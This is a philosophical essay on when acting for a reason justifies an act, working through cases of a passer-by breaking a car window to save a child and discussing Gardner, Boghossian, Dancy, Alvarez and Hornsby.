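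The contradiction seems to come from the rule that makes each person's justification depend on the other's lack of one. Westen abandons that rule for this case and holds that both may shoot, because the state could not consistently say that either had caused a wrongful harm. Another option is to make the right of self-defence depend on something other than whether the attack was justified, such as who started the fight. If both or neither of them started it, they can then have the same status without contradiction. Either change would preserve the view that the facts are enough to justify an action. The contradiction means that we must give up at least one of the assumptions, but it doesn't determine which.

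### Asking people outside the debate

Both sides claim that ordinary people agree with them. In *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson and Darley (1998) tested these claims using experimental methods from social science. They concluded that lay intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with the reasons theory.

The theories differ on the two kinds of agent who are hardest to classify. On the deeds theory, Jill is guilty only of attempted murder and the passer-by in Doll has an excuse. On the reasons theory, Jill is guilty of murder and the passer-by is justified. If people consistently wanted to punish Jill less than an ordinary murderer, that would be evidence against convicting her of murder, at least for someone who thinks, as Robinson does, that the law should stay close to shared judgments of desert.

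Such a result would not show that people consider her justified, since Steinhoff would also accept the lesser charge. We would also learn little about the passer-by in Doll from judgments about punishment, because she should go unpunished whether she is justified or excused. A better survey question would be whether the next person in the same circumstances should do the same thing, provided the survey specified which circumstances count as the same.

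The choice between deeds and reasons also omits the view, held by Gardner, Edwards and Steinhoff, that justification requires both a belief and the existence of the justifying facts. Robinson describes the reasons theory as concerned with the agent's belief that she is justified, "mistaken or not", so evidence against that theory is not evidence against theirs. To test their view, researchers would have to ask whether people consider Jill less justified than someone who shot Earl to save his rival, and separate that judgment from how much people dislike her.

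## Must the agent see that the fact justifies the act?

The thief did not notice the child, and Constable Dadson did not know that the man he shot was a felon. The passer-by in Rescue, by contrast, knows the relevant fact and breaks the window because of it. But she might do this without thinking about whether the fact justifies her act, and philosophers disagree about how much of its justifying force she must grasp.

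| How far her awareness goes | What is true of the passer-by |
|---|---|
| She registers the fact | She sees that a child is overheating, and this leads her to break the glass |
| She treats the fact as favouring the act | She is also disposed to act, plan and answer questions as if the danger were a reason to break the glass |
| She believes that the fact favours the act | She thinks that the danger is a reason to break the glass |
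| She believes that it outweighs what opposes the act | She thinks that the child's life matters more than the owner's window |
| She believes this on good grounds | She has looked properly and judged sensibly |

Gardner's earlier formula requires only that the agent act for the reason, however she recognises it. Steinhoff requires knowledge, but mainly of the facts, so a defender could pass his test without any view about why an attack justifies force. Edwards requires everything in the table, because the agent must regard her reason as undefeated and have reasonable grounds for doing so.

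In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser argues that the reasons for which people act are the things they take to justify acting, and compares several accounts of what "taking" involves. Taking can't require a conscious thought such as "the child's danger favours breaking the window", because people seldom have such thoughts: "we usually reason with reasons, not about them". It can't require earlier reflection either, although Scanlon's account says it does. In an unfamiliar situation, someone may just find it obvious that a fact is a reason, and children act for reasons they have never examined.

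Being disposed to agree that something is a reason is not enough, though. Schlosser imagines George, who picked up racist attitudes as a child. He is still disposed to agree with racist claims, but he rejects them when he reflects and never acts on them. Schlosser therefore proposes that to take something as a reason is, roughly, to be disposed to offer it when someone asks what justifies the act. The passer-by meets this test because she would point at the child. Schlosser adds that something must also go on in the agent's mind when she acts, since a person may be ready to offer a reason only because she knows that others accept it.

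### Why she might have to see the link

Robert Audi held that an agent who acts for a reason has a "connecting belief", which links what she does to what she wants. The passer-by wants the child to live and believes that breaking the glass will save the child. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, lists Audi among those who think that inference involves a similar connecting thought, namely that the premises support the conclusion. The connecting belief about action is less demanding, because someone can believe that breaking the glass will free a child without having any view about whether freeing the child justifies breaking it.

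The best-known argument for something more demanding also concerns inference. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, compares two people. One is a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The other remembers that it rained heavily all night and concludes that the streets are full of puddles. In both cases one thought causes another because of its content, but only the second person infers anything. People also infer badly, from premises that don't support their conclusions, so the difference can't be that rain really does support the conclusion about puddles. Boghossian concludes that inferring requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that (his "taking condition").

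He thinks it also explains why we hold people responsible for how they reason but not for what happens to come into their heads, and why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Someone could build a creature that jumps from the axioms to the theorem, but ordinary people can't see that the axioms support the theorem, so for them the jump wouldn't be an inference.

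The same contrast seems to apply to action. Suppose that seeing a small child reminds a man of how he used to break windows as a boy, and so he breaks this one. The child's presence led him to break it, but it was not his reason for breaking it. One tempting explanation is that he did not see the child's presence as counting in favour of breaking the glass.

In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta adds an argument from doubt. Suppose a mechanic runs up as the passer-by swings her hammer and tells her that the glass is bulletproof. She is still just as sure that the child is overheating, but she now has reason to doubt that this fact supports using a hammer, so her justification for swinging it is weaker. Neta calls this "side defeat" because the doubt concerns the connection between the reason and the act, rather than either of them. An obvious explanation is that she believed the danger supported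 using the hammer and has now lost her grounds for believing it.

Neta rejects that explanation, because a person could keep her belief about what supports what and still learn, say from psychologists, that people with such beliefs are never moved by the reasons in question. Learning this would also undermine her justification. A mere disposition to act on the reason doesn't explain side defeat either, since someone might have good but misleading evidence that she is not exercising the disposition, and such doubts would give her no reason to stop. On Neta's own account, an agent who acts for a reason picks out in thought the connection between the reason and her act *as* a justifying one. The connection explains her act only because she does this, much as a registrar marries two people by pronouncing them married. The account requires the agent to have a concept of justification, but Neta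 thinks any child who can ask why the chicken crossed the road has it.

Side defeat shows that doubts about whether the fact justifies the act matter once an agent has grounds for them. It is less clear that an agent without such doubts needs to believe that the fact justifies the act. Similarly, a driver should stop if she learns that the bridge ahead is unsound, but until then she can cross it without thinking about whether it is sound.

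Kieran Setiya requires a different kind of awareness. Fileva (2013) explains in *A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action* that he starts from a story of Freud's. Freud's sister told him that only his old inkstand spoiled the look of his desk, and later he swept it to the floor with an oddly clumsy movement. He concluded that he had wanted her to buy him a new one. This desire moved him, but he did not break the inkstand for that reason. Setiya denies that Freud had to think it a *good* reason in order to act for it. A philosopher may ask derisive questions to humiliate a visiting speaker while knowing that this is a bad reason to ask them. According to Setiya, Freud lacked knowledge of what he was doing and why.

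Taking something as *one's* reason, in this sense, differs from taking it as a justification. The derisive philosopher knows exactly why he acts but doesn't think his reason justifies the act. If Setiya is right, acting for a reason requires some self-knowledge but no favourable judgement of the reason, so anyone who thinks justification requires such a judgement needs a separate argument.

### The regress

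The standard objection to demanding conditions comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, which follows from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, so Achilles adds a premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add D, and then E. Some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps.

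The passer-by faces the same difficulty if seeing the link means accepting one more premise:

1. A child is overheating in this car.
2. (1) favours breaking the window.
3. (1) and (2) together favour breaking the window.

If she can't act on (1) until she accepts (2), then presumably she can't act on (1) and (2) until she accepts (3). The same would be true at every later step, so she would never lift the hammer.

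In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) raise this problem for Boghossian, along with a second regress about what makes it rational to take premises to support a conclusion. Suppose a detective believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints. But if every inference depends on a rational belief about support, and she gets such beliefs by inference, she can never make a first inference. They also object that children and animals seem to reason without concepts such as *support* or *reason*.

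McHugh and Way don't think the arguments for the taking condition make up for these problems. It would be very odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. The taking condition explains why, since you would be contradicting yourself. But McHugh and Way answer that reasoning so badly by your own standards is irrational anyway, and that it may be enough to require that a thinker not judge her premises irrelevant. Similarly, an agent might act for a reason as long as she doesn't think it is irrelevant to the act.

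Carroll's regress affects only views on which the agent acts *because* she sees that the fact justifies the act. Edwards requires her to regard her reason as undefeated, but his formula doesn't require this judgment to motivate her. The regress about grounds is a greater threat to his view, because he requires the judgment to have reasonable grounds. He can avoid it by requiring only that her grounds be reasonable, not that she judge them reasonable.

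Those who think the agent must see that the fact justifies the act usually reply that seeing this is a skill rather than a premise. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded from Carroll that learning to infer is "learning to do something", which no list of explicit rules can replace. *Inferential transitions* gives a psychological version, on which rules built into the architecture of the mind guide a thinker from one thought to the next, and this is enough for implicit taking. Boghossian uses the example of learning to use a phone. At first you follow the instructions one by one, but after a while you can unlock it while thinking about something else, and the rules you learned still guide you.

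This reply stops the regress but makes the condition much less demanding. If seeing that a fact favours an act is a skill, it is hard to distinguish from *treating* the fact as favouring the act. McHugh and Way don't object to the idea that reasoners do that. They object to requiring a state that represents the fact as favouring the act. Boghossian would require more than treating, because a built-in rule could connect anything to anything without the thinker's approval.

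But a skill is more flexible than a reflex. A skilled rescuer tries the door handle first, chooses the window furthest from the child, and puts down her hammer when the child's mother arrives with the key. The man with the childhood memory would do none of this. This flexibility distinguishes her from him, and it doesn't require her to have any belief about justification.

*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* defends a modest condition of this sort. It holds that an agent can respond to the justifying force of a consideration without judging it to be a reason. It acknowledges that this view requires a controversial reductive account of reasons, one that explains what reasons are in other terms.

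### Habit, instinct and the nurse

People often seem to act on good reasons without thinking of them as reasons. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill gives the example of running for the last bus. You might run because you could reach the stop in time, or because the driver might see you and wait, but you probably considered neither and felt only dismay at being left behind. Butterfill distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen because the agent finds them reasonable. Rats, dogs and infants are capable only of the first kind, while adults are capable of both.

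If a dog drags a drowning child out of a pond, it does what the reasons favour, and perhaps it responds to the child's distress, but few people would call it justified. The simpler explanation is that nobody can hold a dog to account, rather than that justification requires a belief about reasons. We can hold a woman to account if she dives in after the child without thinking, and it would be strange to deny that she was justified just because she had not yet formed an opinion about whether the child's danger justified diving in.

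A case from skilled work looks harder for demanding views. Suppose an experienced nurse glances at a newborn, feels that something is wrong and calls a doctor. The baby has a serious infection. The nurse is responding to a slight change in his skin colour and the way he is lying, but she can't name either sign. She seems justified in calling the doctor, although she doesn't believe that those signs favour doing so.

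Mark Richard puts a similar case to Boghossian. Richard knows two men from conferences, and one day it occurs to him that they are sleeping together, although he can't say what evidence led him to think so. Boghossian replies that this is probably a sudden intuition rather than an inference. He also allows that perception doesn't require taking. When you see a face and believe that it is Paul's, you don't first take your experience to support the belief.

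This suggests a good reply about the nurse. Her reason for calling the doctor is that the baby is ill, and she can say so. The signs she can't name are part of how she *knows* that he is ill, much as most people recognise a friend without being able to describe his features. She may even satisfy Edwards, because if her feelings about babies have usually been right, she has good grounds for trusting this feeling. A student nurse with the same feeling would lack those grounds.

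A nurse whose hand went to the alarm before she had any sense that the baby was ill would be a better example for the modest view, because she could cite nothing except her own surprise. But it would also be less clear that she acted for a reason. Her years of training might explain the movement of her hand better than anything she was aware of.

### Huckleberry Finn

Huckleberry Finn believes that he is unjustified, rather than merely lacking the belief that he is justified. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and his conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he lets them think it is his father, sick with smallpox. They hurry away, and Huck feels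 that he has done wrong.

Jonathan Bennett made the case of Huck Finn famous among philosophers in 1974. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) recounts that Bennett thought Huck's failure to turn Jim in was praiseworthy as well as right. James Montmarquet disagreed, because Huck had no belief that he ought to help Jim and so could not have acted on one. The article rejects Montmarquet's view.

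If Huck only felt a pang that he couldn't bear, he was lucky that it led him to do the right thing, and he might have handed over a stranger with just as good a claim to his help. But perhaps weeks on the raft have taught him to respond to Jim as a person and a friend, although he has no theory that allows for this. In that case, he was moved by the same facts that made it right to protect Jim.

Huck is less of a problem for the idea that an agent must believe her reason favours the act. He might agree that Jim's friendship is *some* reason to protect him, but think the owner's claim outweighs it. He fails the requirement to see his reason as undefeated. He therefore seems to have no justification for lying to the two men on Edwards's formula, while on Gardner's earlier formula he has one, provided he acted for Jim's sake.

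Edwards could accept this and say that a boy who thinks he is doing wrong has not exercised his judgment well. But he argued for the condition on the grounds that people who fail it are culpable, like the surgeon who didn't care whether her patient consented. It is hard to find anything Huck is culpable for. He can't have an ordinary excuse either, since protecting Jim wasn't wrong. The same would be true of a boy whose parents had taught him never to damage property for any reason, and who felt like a vandal when he broke the car window to save the child.

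### Credit for doing the right thing

Philosophers have discussed Huck mainly in connection with moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. Arpaly opens *Moral Worth* with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who goes through a phase of sewing clothes for the poor and feeding tramps in her kitchen. There is nothing wrong with this, but Flaubert doesn't admire her for it, and neither do his readers.

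Arpaly explains such cases by arguing that credit depends on why the person acted. The person must have done the right thing "for the reasons for which the action is right". *From duty for the right reasons* quotes this phrase from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* and groups Julia Markovits with her. On their view, the rescuer deserves credit because the child's danger made it right to break the window and also moved her to do it. She need not think about rightness at all, and if Jim's humanity moved Huck, he deserves credit despite his opinions.

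In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) argues instead that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that this act is right. Huck lacks that knowledge, so his act has no moral worth by this standard. An act based on advice, however, can have moral worth. Suppose the passer-by can't decide whether she may break the window, phones a friend whose moral judgment she has good reason to trust, and breaks it because the friend says that doing so is right. She can meet Sliwa's condition without being able to explain why the act is right.

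In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King (2018) also opposes the view that good people are motivated just by the features that make acts right. She worries that people motivated this way do the right thing only by accident. Someone who deliberately sends a friend a novel sends a first edition by accident if he has no idea that it is one. Similarly, someone who deliberately saves a child, with no idea that this is right, seems to do the right thing by accident. To do the right thing deliberately, she would have to be trying to act rightly.

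Arpaly's defenders can reply that the comparison is unfair, because being a first edition has nothing to do with why the man chose the novel, whereas the child's danger in Rescue is what makes the act right. Someone who reliably cares about such dangers will do the right thing in many similar cases, and not by accident. Many people also find a rescuer chilling if he is moved by the rightness of the rescue and not by the child. But Sliwa and Johnson King need not favor such a rescuer, since a person can care about both.

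A more serious problem for the view that right-making facts are enough is that someone can respond to one such fact and miss the others. A driver might race to free the child because the child is in danger, and be prepared to run down three pedestrians on the way. If the road happens to be empty, he does the right thing for the reason that makes it right, but his judgment is terrible. Some philosophers therefore propose that credit depends on *knowing how* to respond to reasons of the relevant kind. This is the skill reply again, and on this view Huck would still get credit but the driver would not.

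Justification and moral worth need not require the same awareness. Gardner held that he could be justified in mowing the lawn because it was a nice day, which earns him no moral credit whatever he believes about his reasons. Justification therefore requires less of a person's motive than moral worth does. But it might require more of their judgment, because someone who claims a justification is answering a complaint, and that normally includes claiming that the act was all right. Huck could not have given such an answer at the time. He could give it as a grown man who had come to see that slavery was wrong, but it would be honest only if Jim's humanity had motivated him on the river.

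Edwards is right that acting for a good reason isn't enough if the agent ignores everything on the other side. But requiring the agent to give the opposing facts their due weight in practice would be enough to rule out the driver and Edwards's surgeon, who would have operated even if the patient had refused. It would not rule out Huck, who gave a slave-owner's supposed property right about as much weight as it deserved, even though he believed it deserved far more.

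### People who misstate what moved them

All of these conditions assume that there is a fact about which reason an agent acted for. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that agents are often bad at identifying that reason. *Why Did You Really Do It?* (Gascón 2021) describes a study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose those further to the right, and they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Asked for their reasons, they mentioned the knit, the weave or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

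People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson asked participants to predict how much electric shock they would take, and told some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The reassurance did not change the predictions, but most of those who heard it said that it had. The psychologists concluded that we have no direct access to the causes of our choices and work them out much as an observer would, from general ideas about why people do things.

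Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks these studies reveal less than they seem to. The position of the stockings may explain why people came to think that one pair was smoother, but their reason for choosing that pair was its supposed smoothness, and they were right about that reason even though they were wrong about the stockings. Sandis gives the example of Professor Moody, whose moods affect how he marks essays. He finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian on a bad day, but might find it imaginative on a good one. His mood explains why he weighs an essay's merits as he does, but he still marks it on what he takes to be its merits.

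This reading works if people found one pair smoother and then chose it. If they chose it first and noticed it was smoother only when someone asked, smoothness was not their reason. They made up that reason afterwards, which psychologists call confabulation. The results fit both accounts. Sandis allows that people sometimes deceive themselves about their reasons, and claims only that nobody has shown that they do so systematically.

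Sandis, Gascón and Schlosser use different terms, but they all hold that an influence the agent never noticed can explain what she did without being the reason for which she did it. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when many others are present, although their subjects always denied that the others had affected them. Suppose that, in a version of Rescue, the passer-by breaks the window in an empty car park but would have walked on had there been a crowd. The empty car park helps to explain what she did, and she would be surprised to hear it. But her reason for breaking the window was still the child's danger, and the empty car park only made her more likely to act on it.

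Gascón goes further and says that a cause counts as a motivating reason only if the agent consciously considered it. That seems too strict, since it would exclude people who act from instinct or habit. It also fails to distinguish unnoticed influences that favour the act from those that don't. The position of the stockings did not favour choosing them, whereas the colour of the baby's skin did favour calling a doctor, and the nurse responded to it because her experience had made her sensitive to signs of illness. If an unnoticed influence can ever be a reason for which someone acts, it will be one like the colour of the baby's skin.

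Gascón also concludes that, because people are unreliable about their motives, we should in practice mostly judge their justifications by whether the facts they cite are true and really favour the act, and whether they would apply the same standard in similar cases. He makes an exception for obvious mismatches, as when someone punches a man in anger and happens to knock him out of the path of a bus. This is sensible advice for everyday arguments, and it would spare courts some difficult inquiries. But the fact that motives, like lies, are often hard to discover doesn't show that justification is independent of them.

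If motives do matter, people can be wrong about whether they are justified even when they know the relevant facts about their situation. Fileva imagines Jane, who opens a letter addressed to her younger sister. Jane thinks about it first and believes she is doing it to protect her sister from someone's bad influence, but her main motive is curiosity. Fileva uses the case against Setiya, because Jane acts for a reason without knowing which, and proposes that an agent needs only *some* explanation of what she is doing, which may be false. Suppose the sister really is in danger and that this would justify opening the letter. Jane then knows the justifying fact, sees that it favours the act, and judges correctly that it outweighs her sister's privacy. On Gardner's view she may still have only a putative justification, because she is mistaken about her motive.

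## Whether an agent's reason is a fact or a belief

Suppose we are sure that the passer-by broke the window to save a child. We can still ask what her reason was. In Rescue, the natural answer is that a child was overheating. That can't be the answer in Doll, where there was no child, so we are inclined to say her reason was her belief that there was one. But she had the same belief in Rescue and acted on it in the same way.

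Stout presents this puzzle in *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear ...?* as an argument he adapts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Applied to the car, the argument goes as follows.

1. In Doll, the passer-by's reason for breaking the window was not that a child was overheating.
2. So her reason in Doll can only have been that she believed a child was overheating.
3. Whether her belief is true makes no difference to what her reason is.
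4. So in Rescue, too, her reason was that she believed a child was overheating, and not that a child was overheating.

If this argument works, the rescuer acted for a fact about her own mind, as almost everyone does. That would be a problem for Gardner's view that she was justified because she acted for an undefeated reason, namely the child's danger.

### Reasons as states of mind

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that justifying reasons are truths, but that motivating reasons must be "psychologically real" because they explain what people do. The child's danger had no influence on the thief, who didn't know about it. It influences a passer-by only if she believes the child is in danger, which may suggest that her belief is what moves her. This view was once dominant, but few philosophers now hold it.

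Alvarez replies with an analogy. I can't pay for something with money unless I have the money, but what I pay with is the money, not my having it. Similarly, the passer-by can't act on the child's danger unless she believes in it, but her reason can still be the danger. Part of the trouble is that "her belief" can mean either her believing something or what she believes. Lieutenant Short acted on what he believed, that there was a baby in the car. When he discovered the doll in Keene, he learned that this was false, though it was still true that he had believed it.

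Sometimes a person's reason for acting is that she believes something. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, compares a woman who calls the police because she is being followed with a man who sees a doctor because he *believes* he is being followed and suspects that he is paranoid. His reason is a fact about his own mind, while hers is about the person behind her, even if she is mistaken and nobody is there.

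Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, makes a similar point about rules. A football referee should blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have been played, leaving aside injury time. If the rule were to blow it when he *believes* that 90 minutes have been played, a referee who miscounted and stopped the match after 85 would have made no mistake. Someone who thinks reasonable belief is enough for justification might welcome a rule of this sort for car windows. But they would still want the passer-by to look into the car rather than check her own beliefs about it.

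In a recent defence of the mental-state view, *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag argues that an agent who gives her reason by saying "because a child is in there" is expressing her belief, not describing a fact. That would explain why she says the same thing in Doll. It fits less easily with a bystander's statement that she broke the window because a child was in there, since he seems to be talking about the child.

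### Dancy's constraint

Dancy's main objection to the mental-state view is that it makes it impossible to act for a good reason. A motivating reason, he holds, must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of the act: "it must, in this sense, be possible to act for a good reason". The child's danger justifies breaking the window, but if the passer-by's reason is always a state of her mind, that danger can never be her reason for breaking it.

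One reply is that her reason is the *fact* that she believes a child is overheating. This technically satisfies the constraint, since facts can count in favour of acts. But it is usually the wrong fact, because the child's condition is what favours breaking the window. Susanne Mantel replies instead that a motivating reason need only correspond to a justifying reason, not be identical to it, as the belief that a child is overheating corresponds to the fact that one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this helps. If the motivating reason is what the agent believes, it is no longer a mental state, and if it is a mental state, it is still unclear how it could be a good reason for acting.

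Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks the constraint may achieve less than Dancy hopes, because "motivating reason" is ambiguous. Everybody can accept the constraint if the term means what the agent took to count in favour of her act, but if it means whatever explains her act, Dancy cannot rely on the constraint without assuming what he needs to prove. Because Smith uses the term in the second sense, much of what he says could be true of explanatory reasons even if it is false of the reasons for which people act.

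### Reasons that may be false

Dancy himself rejects step 1. In *Practical Reality* (2000), he holds that an agent's reason is what she believes, whether or not it is true. The passer-by's reason in Doll was therefore that a child was overheating, although no child was. This view captures how things seemed to her, and it means the rescuer can act for the same consideration that justifies her.

The difficulty is that a person's reason is supposed to explain what she did. If the passer-by's reason in Doll was that a child was overheating, then something that never happened explains why she broke the window. Most philosophers think explanations are factive, meaning that only truths can explain anything. Dancy does not regard explanations that give an agent's reasons as causal, and he denied that they must be factive. He proposed reading "she broke it because she believed a child was overheating"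 as "she broke it because a child was overheating, as she believed".

Stout calls this "an extraordinary view" and suspects that its appeal comes from a small change of wording. "*Her* reason was that a child was inside, though no child was" sounds tolerable, because "her reason" can mean what she took the reason to be, but "*The* reason she broke it was that a child was inside, though no child was" sounds much worse.

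Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, recounts that Dancy had changed his mind about explanation by 2014. He now says that the act is explained by the fact that the agent did it *for the reason that* a child was overheating, which can be true even if there was no child. He therefore no longer has to say that a falsehood explains the act. But Alvarez still finds it close to contradictory to say that Othello killed Desdemona for the reason that she was unfaithful, although she was not.

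She also argues that Dancy's view fails his own standard. Only truths can justify, so a false motivating reason could never be a justifying one, and the two would again be different sorts of thing. Dancy could answer that what the passer-by in Doll believed might have been true, and would then have justified her. That seems enough to meet his standard, which concerns what a reason is *capable* of being.

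### Facts and apparent reasons

On Alvarez's own view, all reasons are facts. The rescuer's reason was that a child was overheating. The passer-by in Doll had only an "apparent reason", something false that she treated as a reason. The fact that she believed it explains why she broke the window and makes her action intelligible, but it was not her reason for breaking it. The argument therefore goes wrong between steps 1 and 2, because it overlooks the possibility that she acted for no reason.

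Stout says the same about Sally, who runs, mistakenly thinking a bear is chasing her. She thought she had a reason to run, but she didn't have one. He adds that she may have had a different reason, such as a noise in the undergrowth. The passer-by in Doll could similarly cite the small, still shape behind the glass, although Gardner would call that a reason to believe she should break the glass.

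On Alvarez's view, someone who acts sensibly on a false belief has no reason for what she does. This sounds harsh, and one objection is that she has a reason but a bad one, as a blunt knife is still a knife. Alvarez answers with the story of Martin Lang, who paid £100,000 for a supposed Chagall and learned in 2014 that it was a forgery. The painting was not a bad Chagall, because it was not a Chagall at all. Likewise, if the police arrest a man because a witness reported seeing him near the scene of a crime, but the person seen was somebody else, the sighting is no evidence against him.

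A more serious objection comes from Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath. They hold that people act rationally only if they act for reasons that make the act reasonable. The passer-by in Doll acted as rationally as the rescuer, so she must have had such reasons. Comesaña and McGrath think these can't just be facts about how the doll looked, because the rescuer had similar facts and a real child to save, which would make the rescuer more rational. Alvarez replies that acting rationally requires only real or apparent reasons, provided that the agent has formed her beliefs sensibly. This seems a good answer, because it lets us say everything we want to about the passer-by's good sense without deciding whether what moved her counts as a reason.

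### Two kinds of explanation

Hornsby wants to keep both ways of talking. She distinguishes reasons that we give by stating a fact from reasons that we give by saying what someone believes. Sam is heading for Beech Street because he believes that Ann is waiting in a café there, as she mistakenly told him. There is no reason for him to go, but an onlooker who knows what Sam believes can tell us what reason he *has*. (Alvarez objects that the onlooker knows only what moved Sam, and that calling it a reason assumes the point at issue.)

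Hornsby's account of how these kinds of reason are related can be put as follows. If the passer-by broke the window because she believed that a child was overheating, then

- *either* she broke it because she knew that a child was overheating, and so because a child was overheating,
- *or* she broke it because she merely believed this.

The explanation "because she believed it" is true in both cases, but it is incomplete in Rescue. Hornsby models this view on John McDowell's account of perception. Someone who sees a rabbit and someone who hallucinates one may be unable to tell their experiences apart, and it appears to both that there is a rabbit. It doesn't follow that the person who sees it is aware only of an appearance. Similarly, the passers-by in Rescue and Doll may be unable to tell their situations apart, but only the one in Rescue is responding to a child.

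This may seem to give the rescuer an unnecessary second reason. Stout raises a version of that worry against anyone who counts the fact that she believes there is a child as a reason alongside the child's danger. If the belief is a sufficient reason in Doll, the danger looks redundant in Rescue. But if the belief is a reason *only* when it is false, the rescuer has lost a reason by being right. Hornsby can avoid both problems because she holds that the reason is normally what the agent believes, not her believing it. When the belief is true, what she believes *is* the fact, so the two are not separate reasons.

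In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh thinks that the mental-state view, the fact view and the two-kinds view all fail to capture the ordinary concept of a motivating reason. The ordinary concept may not be precise enough to settle the matter. Falsehoods can't be reasons if reasons are essentially things that explain or justify, but they can be if reasons are essentially things we reason from.

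| View | Her reason in Rescue | Her reason in Doll | Can she act for the fact that justifies her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental states | Her belief that a child is overheating | The same | No, though her belief may correspond to it |
| What she believes | That a child is overheating | The same, but false | Yes |
| Facts | That a child is overheating | None, only an apparent reason | Yes |
| Two kinds | That a child is overheating, which she knows | That a child is overheating, which she merely believes | Yes |

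The choice affects what we learn from "she broke it because she believed she was justified". On the mental-state view, every act has this kind of explanation, so saying that a belief *merely* explains an act doesn't distinguish that act from any other. Whether she was justified must then depend on how well her beliefs match the facts. On Dancy's view, her reason is the same in Rescue and Doll, so we can't tell whether she was justified without also finding out whether that reason was true.

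Alvarez and Hornsby distinguish acts explained only by a belief from acts also explained by a fact. In Doll, we can explain the passer-by's act only by what she believed. In Rescue, we can also say that she broke the window because a child was overheating. If Gardner is right, her act is justified only if it has this further explanation. Even a firm belief that she was justified doesn't supply it.

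### Thin ice

The further explanation, that an agent acts because of a fact, requires more than that she acts on a true belief and that the fact favours what she does. Hornsby shows this with a story about a skater.

Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is dangerously thin. The friend is normally reliable, but this time he just wants to keep Edmund away from the middle and has no view about the ice. The ice happens to be thin. Edmund therefore has a true belief and good grounds for it, and the thin ice is an excellent reason to stay at the edge. But he stays there because of what his friend said, not because the ice is thin, and his friend would have said the same thing however thick the ice was.

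The same could happen at the car. Suppose its windows are too dark to see through, and a normally reliable friend tells the passer-by that a child is overheating inside. He has no idea whether anyone is in there, but he has a grudge against the owner and wants the window broken. She breaks it and finds a child. The child's danger favoured breaking the window, and she believed on good grounds that the child was in danger, but the danger had nothing to do with why she broke it.

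Hornsby concludes that people act for a fact only when they know it. Edmund doesn't know that the ice is thin, because his belief is true only by luck. John Hyman argues for the same requirement from the idea of guidance. Someone who bets heavily on the horse Pegasus on a hunch is not guided by the fact that Pegasus will win, even if Pegasus does win. Hyman even defines knowing a fact as being able to be guided by it (Dougherty 2025, *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge*). The knowledge requirement conflicts with Gardner's original claim that a person who acts on a correct hunch acts for the fact she has guessed.

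### A car park full of dolls

The best reply is that the skater's story shows only that the fact must help explain the belief. Hughes (2014, *Is Knowledge the Ability to φ for the Reason that p?*) and Dustin Locke (2015) each argue for this using cases in which a fact causes someone's belief, but the person still seems not to know it.

In Locke's variation on the story, Edmund asks his mother, who has inspected the ice and truthfully tells him that it is too thin. But aliens disguised as his mother have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the ice was safe. Many philosophers would say that Edmund doesn't know that the ice is thin, since he could so easily have asked an alien. Locke thinks Edmund still stays off the ice because it is thin.

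A version with cars may be more persuasive. A prankster has put a lifelike doll in every car in a car park except one, which has a real child inside. The passer-by happens to look into that car, sees the child and breaks the window. She would have been fooled at any of the others, so by the same standard she doesn't know that she is looking at a child. But it is hard to deny that she is breaking the window because a child is overheating, since the child is right in front of her and the dolls are in other cars.

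Cunningham, in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, defends the knowledge requirement against Locke. A fact can cause an act without being the agent's reason for it, even if she would consider it a good reason. For example, nervousness might make someone refuse to climb a cliff, although she does not refuse *on the ground that* she is nervous. Perhaps we think Edmund acts for the fact about the ice only because we notice that it helps cause what he does. This is possible, but unlike the nervous climber, the passer-by in the car park sees the child's danger, treats it as a reason and acts accordingly.

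Cunningham also argues that such cases involve too much luck. At a party, Gordon picks up the only glass of gin and tonic in a row of convincing fakes. He could easily have picked up a fake and been just as confident, so it seems accidental that his belief is true. Cunningham concludes that we should at least doubt whether he drinks because it is gin and tonic. If Locke says this luck doesn't matter, he will find it harder to explain why it should prevent Gordon from *knowing* what is in the glass. This is a fair objection, but Locke could reply that people in these cases do know, an option Cunningham mentions but does not rely on. He could also reply that knowledge requires being right in nearby situations too, whereas acting for a fact requires only the right connection with that fact in the actual situation.

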